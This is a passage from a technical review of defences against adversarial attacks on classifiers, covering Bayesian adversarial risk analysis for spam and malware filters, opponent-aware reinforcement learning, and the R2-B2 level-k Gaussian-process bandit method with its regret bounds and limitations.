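The computation needed grows quickly as the defence covers more kinds of tampering. If a spammer can add or remove any of the 54 words, each message has 2^54 possible originals, about 18 quadrillion. On Spambase with one added word, sampling half of the possible originals kept accuracy at 90.5% and typically halved the running time, but sampling a tenth reduced accuracy to 84.1%.

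### Sampling the originals

Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks A Bayesian Approach*, avoid listing the originals by using approximate Bayesian computation, a way of drawing conclusions from simulations when the probabilities are too hard to calculate. For each file it receives, the defender does the following:

1. Draw a plausible original from a model of clean data, and draw its class.
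2. If the class is one that an attacker would want to disguise, draw the attacker's utilities and beliefs and make the best alteration under that draw. Otherwise, leave the file alone.
3. Keep the original if the simulated result is close enough to the file actually received, and discard it if not.
4. Repeat until there are enough originals, then average the classifier's probabilities over them.

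If step 3 required an exact match, the originals kept would follow the correct distribution, but with many features almost no draws would match. Accepting near matches is faster but somewhat less accurate. Gallego and colleagues measured closeness on the classifier's 12 most important features.

Their test used software files described by 76 yes-or-no features. Half the files were harmless, and the rest were trojans, adware or viruses. A standard statistical classifier assigned 68% of unaltered files to the correct one of these four classes. After an attacker changed at most one feature per malicious file, accuracy fell to 52%. The defence raised it to 66%.

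A simpler defence treated every file that differed from the received one in a single feature as equally likely to be the original. It got 52% right, no better than no defence. So knowing that the attacker could change one feature didn't help by itself; the defender also needed to predict *which* one. However, the method's 66% was achieved with a well-informed defender. As in the main spam test, Gallego and colleagues centred the defender's distributions on the attacker's true values and kept them fairly narrow.

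### Moving the simulation into training

Images have too many pixels for this sampling to be practical. Gallego and colleagues therefore simulate the attacker during training for differentiable classifiers, such as neural networks. A classifier is differentiable if the defender can calculate how a small change in its parameters would change its output. The defender only has to simulate attacks forwards, from the original image to the altered one, which is much easier than working backwards.

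Standard adversarial training trains a classifier on images altered by a particular attack, usually one that follows the gradient to the most damaging change. Gallego and colleagues represent the defender's uncertainty about the attack by adding random noise at each step and randomly varying the step size and number of steps. They also simulate attacks on several plausible versions of the classifier's parameters, because the real attacker may not know the exact ones.

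The training objective rewards correct answers on both clean and altered images. It also penalises differences between the two in the classifier's outputs and in the plausibility the model assigns to each image. If training removes these differences, the defender can classify an incoming image without first reconstructing the original.

The test used 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Gallego Alcalá (2021) reports in *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* that an undefended network recognised 99% of clean digits but only about 50% under the strongest version of one standard attack. The new training kept accuracy higher than standard adversarial training did, especially as the attacks grew stronger. However, both attacks were standard gradient methods that nobody had adapted to this defence.

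Gallego Alcalá also applied this approach to two spam filters, a logistic regression and a neural network. Their accuracy was 93.1% and 93.7% on clean email before the extra training, and 94.6% and 96.0% on attacked email after it. Gallego Alcalá suggests that accuracy rose because training against an attacker also prevents overfitting. Averaging may also have contributed, since the retrained filters averaged the predictions of five sampled sets of parameters, which often improves accuracy even without an attacker.

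More recent work applies the same ideas to classifiers that are themselves Bayesian, meaning that they keep a distribution over their parameters instead of one best estimate. Rios Insua and colleagues had pointed to a theoretical result that certain idealised Bayesian neural networks have no adversarial examples. Researchers have since targeted real Bayesian models, as in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025). *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) describes the attacker as a "stochastic channel", a probabilistic rule that turns the original input into the one received. The framework carries uncertainty about the original input through to the final prediction, as the spam filter does when it sums over possible originals, whereas some other defences try to restore a single clean input and then classify it.

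### Learning to predict through repeated play

A defender who meets the same attacker many times can learn its habits. *Reinforcement Learning under Threats* (Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua, 2018) builds on Q-learning, a method for learning by trial and error. A Q-learner keeps a table of the total reward it expects from each action in each situation, or state. After each move, it shifts the entry for that state and action towards the reward it just received plus the best value it expects from the next state.

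Ordinary Q-learning treats the opponent as part of the environment, so it struggles when the opponent changes its behaviour. A threatened Markov decision process adds the opponent's actions and a forecast of them. When the defender plays d in state s, the attacker plays a, and the state becomes s′, the defender updates its table as follows:

Q(s, d, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, d, a) + α × [r + γ × max over d′ of Σ p(a′ | s′) × Q(s′, d′, a′)]

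Here r is the reward just received, α is the learning rate, and γ is the weight given to future rewards. The sum averages over the attacker's possible next actions a′, weighted by the forecast p. The defender usually plays the action with the highest average value under the forecast, and occasionally tries a random one.

A level-1 defender forecasts each action from how often the attacker has used it. A level-2 defender keeps a second table with its estimate of the attacker's values. After each round, it:

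1. observes both actions, both rewards and the new state;
2. updates the attacker's table, as if the attacker were a level-1 learner who predicts the defender from past frequencies;
3. forecasts that the attacker will usually play the best action in that table;
4. updates its own table with this forecast.

Each further level adds another table, so the resources needed grow roughly in proportion to the level. Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2019) prove in *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* that the update rule converges if the attacker's strategy stays fixed. The proof doesn't cover an attacker who is also learning, so only experiments support using the method against one.

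In one experiment, a player chooses between two boxes, one worth +50 and the other −50. The opponent tracks the player's recent choices and puts the +50 in the box it estimates the player is less likely to open. An ordinary Q-learner averaged about −20, a level-1 player that gave more weight to recent moves averaged 0, and a level-2 player averaged about +40. The level-2 player assumed that the opponent was a level-1 Q-learner, which was wrong but close enough to be useful.

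Other experiments use the game of Chicken, in which each player can yield or hold firm. A player who yields to a firm opponent gets −2 and the opponent gets 1. If both yield, each gets 0, and if both hold firm, each gets −4. The level-1 player ended up yielding to WoLF-PHC, an established algorithm for learning in games, while the level-2 player got WoLF-PHC to yield.

A 2026 revision of *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* adds tests against newer opponents, in which level 2 does less well. One opponent is LOQA, a 2024 algorithm that tries to steer how its opponent learns. The level-2 player kept expecting LOQA to yield, but LOQA never did, and both were stuck at −4. In the two-box game, a level-3 player exploited a level-2 opponent but failed to exploit a level-1 opponent, because it expected more sophisticated play.

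The remedy in both cases was to keep several models of the opponent and give more weight to those that had predicted its moves correctly. Against LOQA, a player using this approach recognised that its opponent would always hold firm, so it yielded and scored −2, the most it could get. The revision also compares the approach with MBOM, a 2022 method that also mixes several levels of reasoning. In a matching game with an equilibrium value of 0, both averaged about 0.45 against a fixed opponent. Against an opponent that reasoned about the player, the new approach averaged 0.86 and MBOM averaged 0.14.

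Predicting the right level doesn't help if the model leaves out what the opponent responds to. In the 2018 tests, one opponent in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma copied the player's previous move. A player whose forecast ignored previous moves drove both sides into permanent defection, whereas one that remembered the last round learned to cooperate.

All these games are tiny compared with an attack on an image classifier, and the players see each other's actions and rewards after every round. In practice, a defender can rarely see an attacker's reward. Gallego and colleagues reply that defenders can often learn afterwards, from logs and forensic reports, what an attacker did and what damage it caused. But that damage is only a rough guide to what the attacker gained, and in the two-box game the defender assumed that the opponent's gain equalled its own loss.

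### Common knowledge or subjective probabilities

Adversarial risk analysis grew out of dissatisfaction with equilibrium analysis. To find an equilibrium when the sides' interests aren't exactly opposed, an analyst needs both sides' payoffs. The standard theory also assumes that these payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that each side knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Bayesian games relax this by letting each player have private information, but the players must still share a prior distribution over that information.

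Rios Insua and colleagues argue that neither assumption is realistic in security, because attackers try to hide their goals and knowledge. A defender has to act on its own judgement of the attacker anyway, so it should state how uncertain that judgement is. Wang and Neil add that equilibria become harder to compute as models become more realistic.

The best argument for equilibrium play is that its guarantee doesn't depend on the defender's beliefs about the attacker. The defender needs only its own payoffs to work out that the coin toss in the small game holds the attacker to a 45% success rate. The forecast that led to d1 put that rate at 34%, but this figure is an average over the defender's guesses about the attacker. If the attacker prefers a2, it succeeds 70% of the time. Before the first attack, the defender may have no evidence about the attacker, in which case the 34% depends almost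 entirely on the distributions the defender happened to choose.

A Bayesian can answer that the guarantee sacrifices a lot of expected payoff if the worst case is unlikely, and that a defender worried about a well-informed attacker can give that possibility more weight. In the example, the best reply changes to d2 once the probability of a1 falls below 5/12. But d2 is also a pure strategy, and an attacker who learns of the switch can exploit it.

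The experiments don't settle this dispute, because none of the classifier tests includes a randomised equilibrium defence. The "game-theoretic" rival in the spam tests was a filter that treated the spammer's beliefs as known. Gallego Alcalá shows that if the defender is certain of the attacker's goals and beliefs, the Bayesian spam filter reduces to a method that Dalvi and colleagues published in 2004. They found computing an equilibrium too complex, so their method trains a filter on clean email, finds the spammer's best response, and then finds the best filter against that response. The rival filter was therefore also a best response to a predicted attacker, and its losses show the harm in being too sure of the prediction.

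## Computing the reply when payoffs are unknown

To find a best response, a defender needs to know what the attacker is likely to do and how well each reply would work. In the small game, a table gives the payoff for every combination of moves. The operator of an image classifier has no such table, because there are too many possible alterations and transformations to try them all. R2-B2 estimates the missing payoffs from the combinations the two sides have already played.

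Dai and colleagues describe the algorithm from the attacker's side, but it works the same way for the defender. The attacker's payoff is the attack score, the highest probability the classifier assigns to any wrong class. The defender's payoff is 1 minus that score. If the classifier assigns 55% to the correct class and 30% to the most likely wrong class, the attacker's payoff is 0.3 and the defender's is 0.7.

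A higher payoff for the defender doesn't always mean a correct label, because the attack succeeds whenever the attack score is above the probability of the correct class. Suppose one transformation leaves the correct class at 35% and a wrong class at 40%, while another leaves them at 55% and 45%. The defender's payoff is 0.60 with the first transformation, where the attack succeeds, but only 0.55 with the second, where it fails.

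### One round of the game

In each round, a level-1 defender does the following:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the attacks, transformations and payoffs of earlier rounds.
2. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the payoff of each transformation against each attack.
3. Average each transformation's bounds over the attacker's level-0 distribution, which gives the probability of each attack in this round.
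4. Play the transformation with the highest average.
5. Observe the attack and the payoff, and add them to the data.

The Gaussian process assumes that similar combinations of moves have similar payoffs. A function called the kernel measures the similarity k(z, z′) of two combinations, where z stands for an attack and a transformation together. With the common squared exponential kernel, similarity is 1 for identical combinations and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. The estimates for a combination z are:

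- predicted payoff: μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y
- uncertainty: s(z), where s²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(z)

Here y lists the past payoffs, k(z) lists the similarity of z to each past combination, and K is the table of similarities between the past combinations. The noise in the observed payoffs has variance σ², and I is the identity matrix.

With a single past observation and no noise, the formulas reduce to μ = k × y and s² = 1 − k². Suppose the observed payoff y was 0.5, on a scale where the prediction μ is 0 and the uncertainty s is 1 before any data. For a combination whose similarity k to the observed one is 0.8, the prediction rises to 0.4 and the uncertainty falls to 0.6. At a similarity of 0.1, the prediction is 0.05 and the uncertainty is still above 0.99.

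The upper confidence bound for attack a and transformation d is

U(a, d) = μ(a, d) + √β × s(a, d)

and the level-1 defender plays the d that maximises

Σ P(a) × U(a, d)

where P(a) is the level-0 probability of attack a and the sum runs over all attacks. At higher levels, a single predicted attack replaces this distribution.

In the small game, the defender's true payoffs are 0.9 and 0.3 for d1 (against a1 and a2) and 0.2 and 0.8 for d2. Suppose the attacker tosses a fair coin and the defender has so far mostly played d1, so it knows less about d2. With a bonus of twice the uncertainty, its estimates might be:

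| | Prediction against a1 | Prediction against a2 | Uncertainty of each | Average prediction | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **d1** | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.600 | 0.700 |
| **d2** | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.475 | 0.775 |

The defender plays d2, even though d1 is predicted to do better. This lets 50% of attacks through instead of 40%, but it improves the estimates for d2. Once the estimates are close to the true payoffs and their uncertainty is below 0.1, the average bound for d2 falls below 0.7 and the defender returns to d1.

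The theory requires a much larger bonus than the one in this example. Dai and colleagues set β = 2 ln(N t² π² / 3δ), where N is the number of actions the player has, t is the round, and δ is the accepted risk that the bounds fail. For 100 actions, 150 rounds and a 10% risk, β is about 36, so the bonus is six times the uncertainty. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues introduced this selection rule in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) and found that it worked better in practice with β divided by five. That would reduce the bonus to 2.7 times the uncertainty.

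The formula also has a small error. Dai and colleagues need the bounds to hold for every pair of moves, so N should count pairs, according to the lemma they cite from Srinivas and colleagues. With 100 actions on each side, this correction raises the multiplier from 6.0 to 6.7, which doesn't affect their conclusions.

### What the regret bound guarantees

Theorem 2 of R2-B2 applies to a level-1 defender who knows the attacker's level-0 distribution in each round. With probability at least 1 − δ, the defender's expected regret after T rounds is at most

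√(C × T × β × γ), with C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/σ²)

γ is the same quantity as in the bound for GP-MW, so for smooth functions with few inputs the average regret per round again tends to zero.

The proof bounds the regret of a single round in four steps. Let f be the true payoff, d* the best fixed transformation and d the one the defender plays. E stands for the average over the attacker's draw a. The regret for the round is E[f(a, d*) − f(a, d)], and this is:

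1. at most E[U(a, d*) − f(a, d)], because the upper bound is no lower than the true payoff;
2. at most E[U(a, d) − f(a, d)], because the defender chose the transformation with the highest average bound;
3. equal to E[μ(a, d) + √β × s(a, d) − f(a, d)], by the definition of U;
4. at most E[2√β × s(a, d)], because the true payoff is no more than √β × s below the prediction.

The defender can therefore lose a lot in a round only if it was very uncertain about the combination that came up. But observing that combination reduces the uncertainty, so such losses can't continue for long. Srinivas and colleagues turn this into a limit on the sum of the squared uncertainties, which gives the bound in the theorem.

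Step 2 works only if d* is fixed before the attacker makes its draws. Dai and colleagues define d* as the best transformation in hindsight, which depends on those draws. In the small game, d1 is the better reply to a fair coin, but in about 4% of 100-round games a2 comes up so often that d2 would have done better. The proof therefore covers regret measured against the action that is best on average, which Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) call pseudo-regret in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. Measuring regret against the best transformation in hindsight adds a term of order √(T log N), so average regret still tends to zero.

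The theorem describes how regret grows, but its bound is too loose to be useful for a short game. Dai and colleagues' synthetic games had 100 actions per player and ran for 150 rounds. With a prior variance of 1 and a 10% chance that the bound fails, the bound on regret is at least 295. Regret in these games could not exceed 150 anyway, because payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

Researchers have since tightened the bounds for GP-UCB, the version without an opponent. For the squared exponential kernel, *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) reduces the bound from the order of √(T lnᵈ⁺² T) to √(T ln² T), so the number of dimensions d no longer appears in the exponent. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning* (Takeno, Iwazaki and Takeuchi, 2026) still describes the known bound for GP-UCB as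 suboptimal, and gives near-optimal bounds for modified versions. These improvements may not carry over to R2-B2, because the 2025 proof depends on how GP-UCB picks its own queries, and in a game the attacker picks half of each combination.

### Low regret with many successful attacks

Regret compares the defender with the best *fixed* transformation, which may itself perform poorly. A defender who always plays d1 against the fair coin has no expected regret, yet 40% of attacks succeed. If an attack defeats every available transformation, regret is zero even though the attack always succeeds.

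The comparison also takes the attacker's moves as given, although a feedback-driven attacker would have moved differently if the defender had replied differently. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that ordinary regret has no natural interpretation against such an opponent. For example, suppose an attacker gives up if its first query meets d2, but switches to an unbeatable attack if it meets d1. A defender that starts with d1 then loses every round. Its regret for the later rounds is zero because no transformation would have stopped the attacks actually sent, even though starting with d2 would have prevented them.

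Arora and colleagues propose measuring policy regret instead, which compares the player's result with what would have happened if it had played the fixed action from the start. They prove that no algorithm can make policy regret grow more slowly than T against every adaptive opponent. An algorithm can do so if the opponent remembers only a limited number of recent rounds. The player holds each action for a block of rounds longer than the opponent's memory and learns from the average result of each block. But attack programs often have long memories. Parsimonious, for instance, builds each query on everything it has kept from earlier ones.

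R2-B2's bonus for uncertainty gives some weight to learning about payoffs, but the algorithm doesn't account for how a reply might influence the attacker's next query. Dai and colleagues list planning several rounds ahead as future work.

### Replying to one simulated attack

Averaging over all possible attacks can take a lot of computation. R2-B2-Lite reduces the computation by drawing one simulated attack from the level-0 distribution and playing the transformation with the highest upper bound against that attack.

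This saving makes the defence weaker. In the small game with known payoffs, when the attacker chooses between a1 and a2 by tossing a fair coin, the full method always plays d1 and the attack succeeds 40% of the time. R2-B2-Lite simulates the attacker's choice with its own coin toss, then plays d1 if it gets a1 and d2 if it gets a2. The two tosses are independent, so all four combinations are equally likely and the attack succeeds (0.1 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.2)/4 = 45% of the time. More data cannot close this gap, because the defender already knows the payoffs.

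The gap changes as the attacker becomes more predictable:

| Probability of a1 | Success against full R2-B2 | Success against R2-B2-Lite | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40.0% | 45.0% | 5.0 |
| 70% | 28.0% | 38.2% | 10.2 |
| 90% | 16.0% | 21.8% | 5.8 |
| 99% | 10.6% | 11.3% | 0.7 |

At 50%, R2-B2-Lite often picks the worse transformation, but this lowers the payoff only slightly because d1 and d2 are almost equally good on average. At 70%, it makes the mistake less often, but each mistake lowers the payoff more. The mistakes become rare as the attacker settles on a1, and the difference disappears.

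Theorem 4 gives the general result. Let ω be an upper limit on the total variance of the attacker's draw in a given round, added up over all dimensions. The expected regret of R2-B2-Lite is then at most of the order of

Σ √ω + √(T × β × γ)

where the sum runs over the rounds. The second term is the same as for full R2-B2, and the first is the cost of replying to the wrong attack. To derive it, Dai and colleagues use the fact that the real and simulated attacks are independent draws from the same distribution, so the average squared distance between them is twice the variance. They then assume a limit on how fast the upper bound can change as the attack changes. The proof treats this limit as a constant, although the surrogate and its bonus change every round.

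If ω stays constant, the first term grows in proportion to T and the theorem doesn't guarantee that average regret will vanish. If ω shrinks like 1/t, the sum grows only like 2√T. This helps the defender because an attacker that learns usually tries a wide range of perturbations at first and later concentrates on the ones that worked. To exploit what it has learned, the attacker has to become more predictable, so a single simulated draw comes close to the real attack.

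Random search never concentrates this way. In one of Dai and colleagues' tests, the attacker draws eight numbers, each between −2 and 2. Two independent draws are typically about 4.6 units apart, which is more than the 4-unit range of each number. Theorem 4 therefore gives no useful guarantee in that test, although R2-B2-Lite still reduced the number of successful attacks.

Dai and colleagues also used R2-B2-Lite against attackers running GP-UCB and Thompson sampling. Since GP-UCB is deterministic, one simulation gives the exact attack. Against Thompson sampling, the defender replied to its own draw from the attacker's distribution, not to the attacker's actual draw. The defence worked well against both. Thompson sampling usually concentrates as it gathers data, so its result fits the theorem, but they don't report how much the draws varied.

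### Running the method on images

A Gaussian process works poorly with thousands of inputs, so Dai and colleagues compressed the images with a variational autoencoder. One neural network, the encoder, reduces an image to a few numbers, and another, the decoder, turns those numbers back into an image. The researchers reduced the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit to two numbers. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, they reduced 3,072 pixel values to eight numbers.

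The defender encodes the image it receives, adds a number between −2 and 2 to each part of the code, and decodes the result. It then limits the change to each pixel to 0.2 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. The surrogate therefore has to learn a function of both players' moves, which together make 4 inputs for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10.

Compression also limits the defender, because eight numbers cannot describe every pattern of small pixel changes. The defender may therefore be unable to cancel an attack that doesn't use the autoencoder. In the main image tests, both sides used the same autoencoder, which kept the attacks within a space the defender could model. Dai and colleagues point out that the two sides could easily use different autoencoders. The Parsimonious attack, which they tested separately, changes the pixels directly.

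With so many possible attacks, the defender has to estimate the average in step 3 from a sample. Dai and colleagues drew 500 simulated attacks for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, where the space is larger. R2-B2-Lite draws only one. In the small game, a defender who sampled 10 tosses of the fair coin would concede 43.8%, compared with 40.4% for 100 tosses. An image game has many more moves to compare, so it needs larger samples.

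The surrogate also takes computing time. Fitting an exact Gaussian process requires solving a system of equations, and the time this takes grows with the cube of the number of observations. That is easy for 150 rounds but impractical for a service that keeps millions of queries in one model. Dai and colleagues suggest approximate Gaussian processes for long games. In the image tests, they also refitted the kernel's settings every ten rounds, whereas the theorems assume that the defender knows the right settings from the start.

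Learning during a live attack is risky because the defender has to try replies before it knows which ones work. In the main image tests, each game began with five random combinations of moves whose payoffs both sides could observe. When Dai and colleagues tested the defence against Parsimonious on 70 images, the attack succeeded on 7 during the defender's initial exploration. The payoffs are specific to each image, so a defender that has learned to protect one image may have to explore again for the next.

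A company that runs its own classifier could avoid some of this risk by trying several transformations privately before it answers a query. These trials would show it the probabilities the classifier gives after each transformation, but not which class is correct. Dai and colleagues instead give the defender the same limited access as the attacker, and argue that a defence against a query-efficient attack should be query-efficient too.

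### How the defender would know the correct class

After each round, the defender needs to know which attack it faced and what payoff it received. In the main image tests, its data included the attacker's encoded perturbation, which a real defender couldn't separate from the original image. For the Parsimonious test, Dai and colleagues replaced this with the encoding of the received image, which any defender can calculate. They call this setting realistic because the defender only has to receive the image and reply to it.

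The payoff is a more serious problem because calculating it requires knowing the correct class. The attack score is the highest probability of any *wrong* class, and the loss that Dai and colleagues used as the payoff in the Parsimonious test also depends on the correct class. An attacker usually knows what the original image shows, but a deployed defender needs the classifier to find out.

Dai and colleagues don't explain how a deployed defender would get this information. They note that the defender can work out the attacker's payoff from its own, since the two add up to a constant, but this assumes the defender can observe its own payoff. Their experiments therefore show how well the method works when someone reveals the correct class after every round. A company can do this when it tests its system on labelled images. In some services the correct class becomes known later, for example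 when a user reports a missed spam message, but an attack that lasts a few hundred queries could be over by then.

One substitute for known payoffs is the classifier's own prediction. *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (2021) proposes a layer that alters each incoming image to make the classifier more confident in the label it already favours. This makes a correct label harder for an attacker to change, but if the attacker has already changed the label, it reinforces the mistake.

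*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) retested the anti-adversary layer and eight other methods that run an optimisation for each input. The layer's original evaluation had reported 79.2% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, but the retest measured 66.6%, the same as for the classifier without the layer. The retest's attack used only the final labels, which the layer is designed to leave unchanged. An R2-B2 defender that relied on predicted labels would have a similar weakness, because its payoffs would be wrong as soon as an attack succeeded.

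None of the nine methods that Croce and colleagues tested clearly improved on an ordinary robust classifier, and they made each classification between 2 and 518 times slower. These results are a reason for caution about defences that optimise their reply to each input, although the tests did not include R2-B2.

A defender who can link a series of queries might answer all of them with the label of the first. This could work if the attack starts from the original image, but it would fail against the label-only search that starts from a picture of something else and moves towards the original, because the first label would then be the one the attacker wants.

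Other defences don't use labels. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) protects CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text descriptions. The defence alters a suspicious image to move the model's internal representation of it as far as possible from where the attacker left it. This raised accuracy on attacked images by 36.5 percentage points on average and reduced accuracy on clean images by 1.8 points. The attacker had full access to the model's weights but didn't know about the defence.

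*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) describes a defence that combines the model's representations of several slightly shifted copies of the image. This defence also needs no label, and it raised accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 93.3% to 93.6%. But neither defence predicts the attacker's next move, so their results don't show that R2-B2 would work without labels.

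True labels can also leak into a test through the attack. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) points out that an attack designed to push an image away from its true class contains information about where that class lies. If the classifier had mislabelled the image even before the attack, a defence that reverses the push may produce the correct label and get credit for restoring it. Dai and colleagues avoided this problem by using only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, but they gave their defender the true class directly through the payoff.

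### The effect on harmless images

Dai and colleagues report no results for unattacked images. Their defender assumes that every image contains a perturbation, and even a reply that adds nothing to the code changes the image, because the image still passes through the autoencoder. On CIFAR-10, the defence may change each pixel by up to 0.05, which is more than the limit of about 0.03 that Croce and colleagues set for most of the attacks in their tests on the same dataset. A badly chosen transformation might well cause errors of its own.

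Even a low error rate matters if attacks are rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 is an attack, and a defence lowers the attack's success rate from 80% to 10% but makes the classifier mislabel an extra 1% of harmless images. For every 1,000 images, the defence prevents 0.7 successful attacks and adds about 10 errors. It is worth using only if a successful attack does more than 14 times as much harm as an ordinary error.

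A defender could reduce this damage by transforming only suspicious images, but that requires a reliable detector. The CLIP defence treats an image as suspicious if weak noise hardly changes its representation. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) found that this test wrongly flags harmless images. Replacing it with a test that uses stronger noise raised accuracy on clean images from 61.7% to 73.2%, averaged over eight datasets, without reducing accuracy on attacked ones.

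R2-B2 could also account for harmless images in its level-1 average by adding "no alteration" to the list of possible attacks, with a probability equal to the share of harmless images. In the example above, that probability would be 99.9%, so the defender would choose a strong transformation only if it did almost no damage to harmless images. Gallego and colleagues do something similar when they simulate attacks on malware detectors, where the attacker leaves harmless files unchanged. In R2-B2, however, the defender would still need to know the correct class, now for harmless images as well as attacked ones.

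## Reasoning further ahead, and the cost of a wrong guess

A level-2 attacker simulates the level-1 defender's reply and prepares for it. The defender can then simulate the level-2 attacker, and so on, with no natural place to stop.

### The rules from level 2 upwards

In each round of R2-B2, a level-2 attacker works out which transformation a level-1 defender would play. It then chooses the perturbation with the highest upper confidence bound against that one transformation. A level-3 defender repeats both calculations and picks the transformation with the highest bound against the resulting perturbation. In general, a defender at level 3 or above uses these rules:

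- attack(k − 1) = the a that maximises U_A(a, defence(k − 2))
- defence(k) = the d that maximises U_D(attack(k − 1), d)

U_A and U_D are the upper bounds on the attacker's and the defender's payoffs. There is no averaging, because a player at level 1 or above has only one predicted move. A level-2 defender chooses its reply in the same way, but predicts the attack that maximises the average of U_A over its own level-0 distribution.

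The information a defender needs therefore depends on whether its level is odd or even. At odd levels, the chain of simulations starts from the attacker's level-0 strategy, so the defender needs a copy of the attack program. At even levels, it starts from the defender's own level-0 strategy, so the defender needs to know what the attacker believes about the defence's default behaviour.

Higher levels also require more knowledge of the game so far. According to Dai and colleagues, a level-1 player needs the opponent's past moves but not the payoffs the opponent observed. From level 2 up, a player must reproduce the opponent's surrogate model, which depends on those payoffs. A level-2 attacker must also know which transformations the defender applied in earlier rounds, and an ordinary black-box attacker doesn't see them. Such an attacker would probably need its own copy of the defence to experiment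 on.

### What Theorem 3 guarantees

Theorem 3 of R2-B2 applies to a player at level k, for any k of 2 or more, whose opponent is at exactly level k − 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the player's regret after T rounds is at most

√(C × T × β × γ)

This is the same expression as in Theorem 2, but there it limited only the expected regret against an opponent who might randomise. Here the opponent's move is predictable, so the proof follows the same steps without averaging over possible attacks. It relies on the defender having chosen the transformation with the highest upper bound against the actual attack.

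The argument holds whichever transformation the defender's choice is compared with, even one chosen in hindsight, so Theorem 3 avoids the difficulty with hindsight in the proof of Theorem 2. The comparison can even use a different transformation in each round, so the proof gives a stronger result than the theorem states: the player does nearly as well as somebody who knew all the payoffs and saw every move in advance. A level-1 player has no such guarantee. In the small game, the level-1 defender concedes 40% to a fair-coin attacker, while a defender who saw each toss would concede 15%.

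Dai and colleagues conclude that the average regret of a player one level above its opponent converges to zero faster than that of a level-0 player using GP-MW. They base this on extra terms in GP-MW's regret bound, such as √(T log N), where N is the number of actions. But both bounds also contain √(T × β × γ), which outgrows the extra terms because β already includes log N, so the two bounds grow at the same rate. Comparing upper bounds is also weak evidence about the players' actual regret.

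The guarantee holds only if the opponent reasons exactly one level below the defender. If the defender simulates the wrong attack, it maximises the upper bound against a move the opponent didn't make. The proof then no longer applies, so the theorem places no limit on the loss.

### How much extra computation each level needs

Each additional level requires one more search for the action with the highest upper bound. Dai and colleagues expect players to favour low levels because of this extra computation.

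In a two-player game, however, going beyond level 1 adds little computation, and choosing the right level is the harder problem. With 100 actions on each side, a level-1 player calculates 100 × 100 = 10,000 bounds to find the action with the best average. Each further level needs only 100 more, because the opponent's move is now fixed. A level-5 player calculates 10,400 bounds, 4% more than a level-1 player.

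Sampling can make deep reasoning less reliable. If there are too many actions to average over exactly, the simulated level-1 move is only an estimate. A player who samples too few actions may predict the wrong move and carry that error into every higher level.

The number of possible chains also grows when there are three or more players. In a three-player game, a level-2 player may face two level-1 opponents, or one at level 1 and one at level 0, in which case either opponent could be the level-1 player. A level-3 player has to know which of these three situations the level-2 player has in mind. This would matter to a defender facing several attackers who take account of each other.

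### Best responses that go round in a circle

The small game shows what happens as the levels rise. Suppose the level-0 attacker tosses a fair coin between a1 and a2, and each player correctly assumes that its opponent is one level below:

- **Level 1:** the defender plays d1, and 40% of attacks succeed.
- **Level 2:** the attacker answers d1 with a2, which succeeds 70% of the time.
- **Level 3:** the defender answers a2 with d2, which reduces this to 20%.
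- **Level 4:** the attacker answers d2 with a1, which succeeds 80% of the time.
- **Level 5:** the defender answers a1 with d1, which reduces this to 10%.

The level-5 defender makes the same move as the level-1 defender, so the sequence repeats every four levels. A level-101 defender also plays d1. The sequence never reaches the equilibrium, because the best response to a single predicted move in this game is another single move, while the equilibrium requires both sides to randomise.

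The next table gives the attacker's success rate for different combinations of levels.

| | Level-0 attacker (fair coin) | Level-2 attacker (a2) | Level-4 attacker (a1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level-1 defender (d1)** | 40% | 70% | 10% |
| **Level-3 defender (d2)** | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| **Equilibrium defender (fair coin)** | 45% | 45% | 45% |

The level-1 defender gets its best result against a level-4 attacker, without trying to predict one. The attacker expected a level-3 defender and prepared for d2. A defender's result therefore doesn't always get worse as its estimate of the attacker's level gets further from the truth.

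The recursion can also end immediately if the level-0 strategy is good enough. If the defender's default is to toss a fair coin between d1 and d2, a1 and a2 each succeed 45% of the time, so a level-1 attacker gains nothing by predicting this strategy correctly.

The cycle also depends on neither side seeing the other's move before choosing. If the defender sees the attack first, the attacker does best to play a2 every time, and deeper reasoning doesn't change that. Levels above 1 therefore matter most when the defender has to commit before the attack.

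### The synthetic games

Dai and colleagues compared the levels in synthetic games whose payoff functions they drew at random from a Gaussian process. In one set the players had the same payoffs, in another their payoffs were unrelated, and in a third one player's gain was the other's loss. For each kind of game, the researchers drew ten payoff functions and started play from five different points on each. The level-0 players used GP-MW.

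In all three kinds of game, a player one level above its opponent did better than when both stayed at level 0. The players with R2-B2-Lite, which replies to one simulated move, gained less from reasoning at level 1 than those with the full method. Repeating the tests with random search and EXP3 as the level-0 strategies gave similar results. (Dai and colleagues measured each player's shortfall from the highest payoff anywhere in the game. An opponent with opposing interests would rarely allow that payoff, so the figures are useful for comparing players but not for checking whether regret vanishes.)

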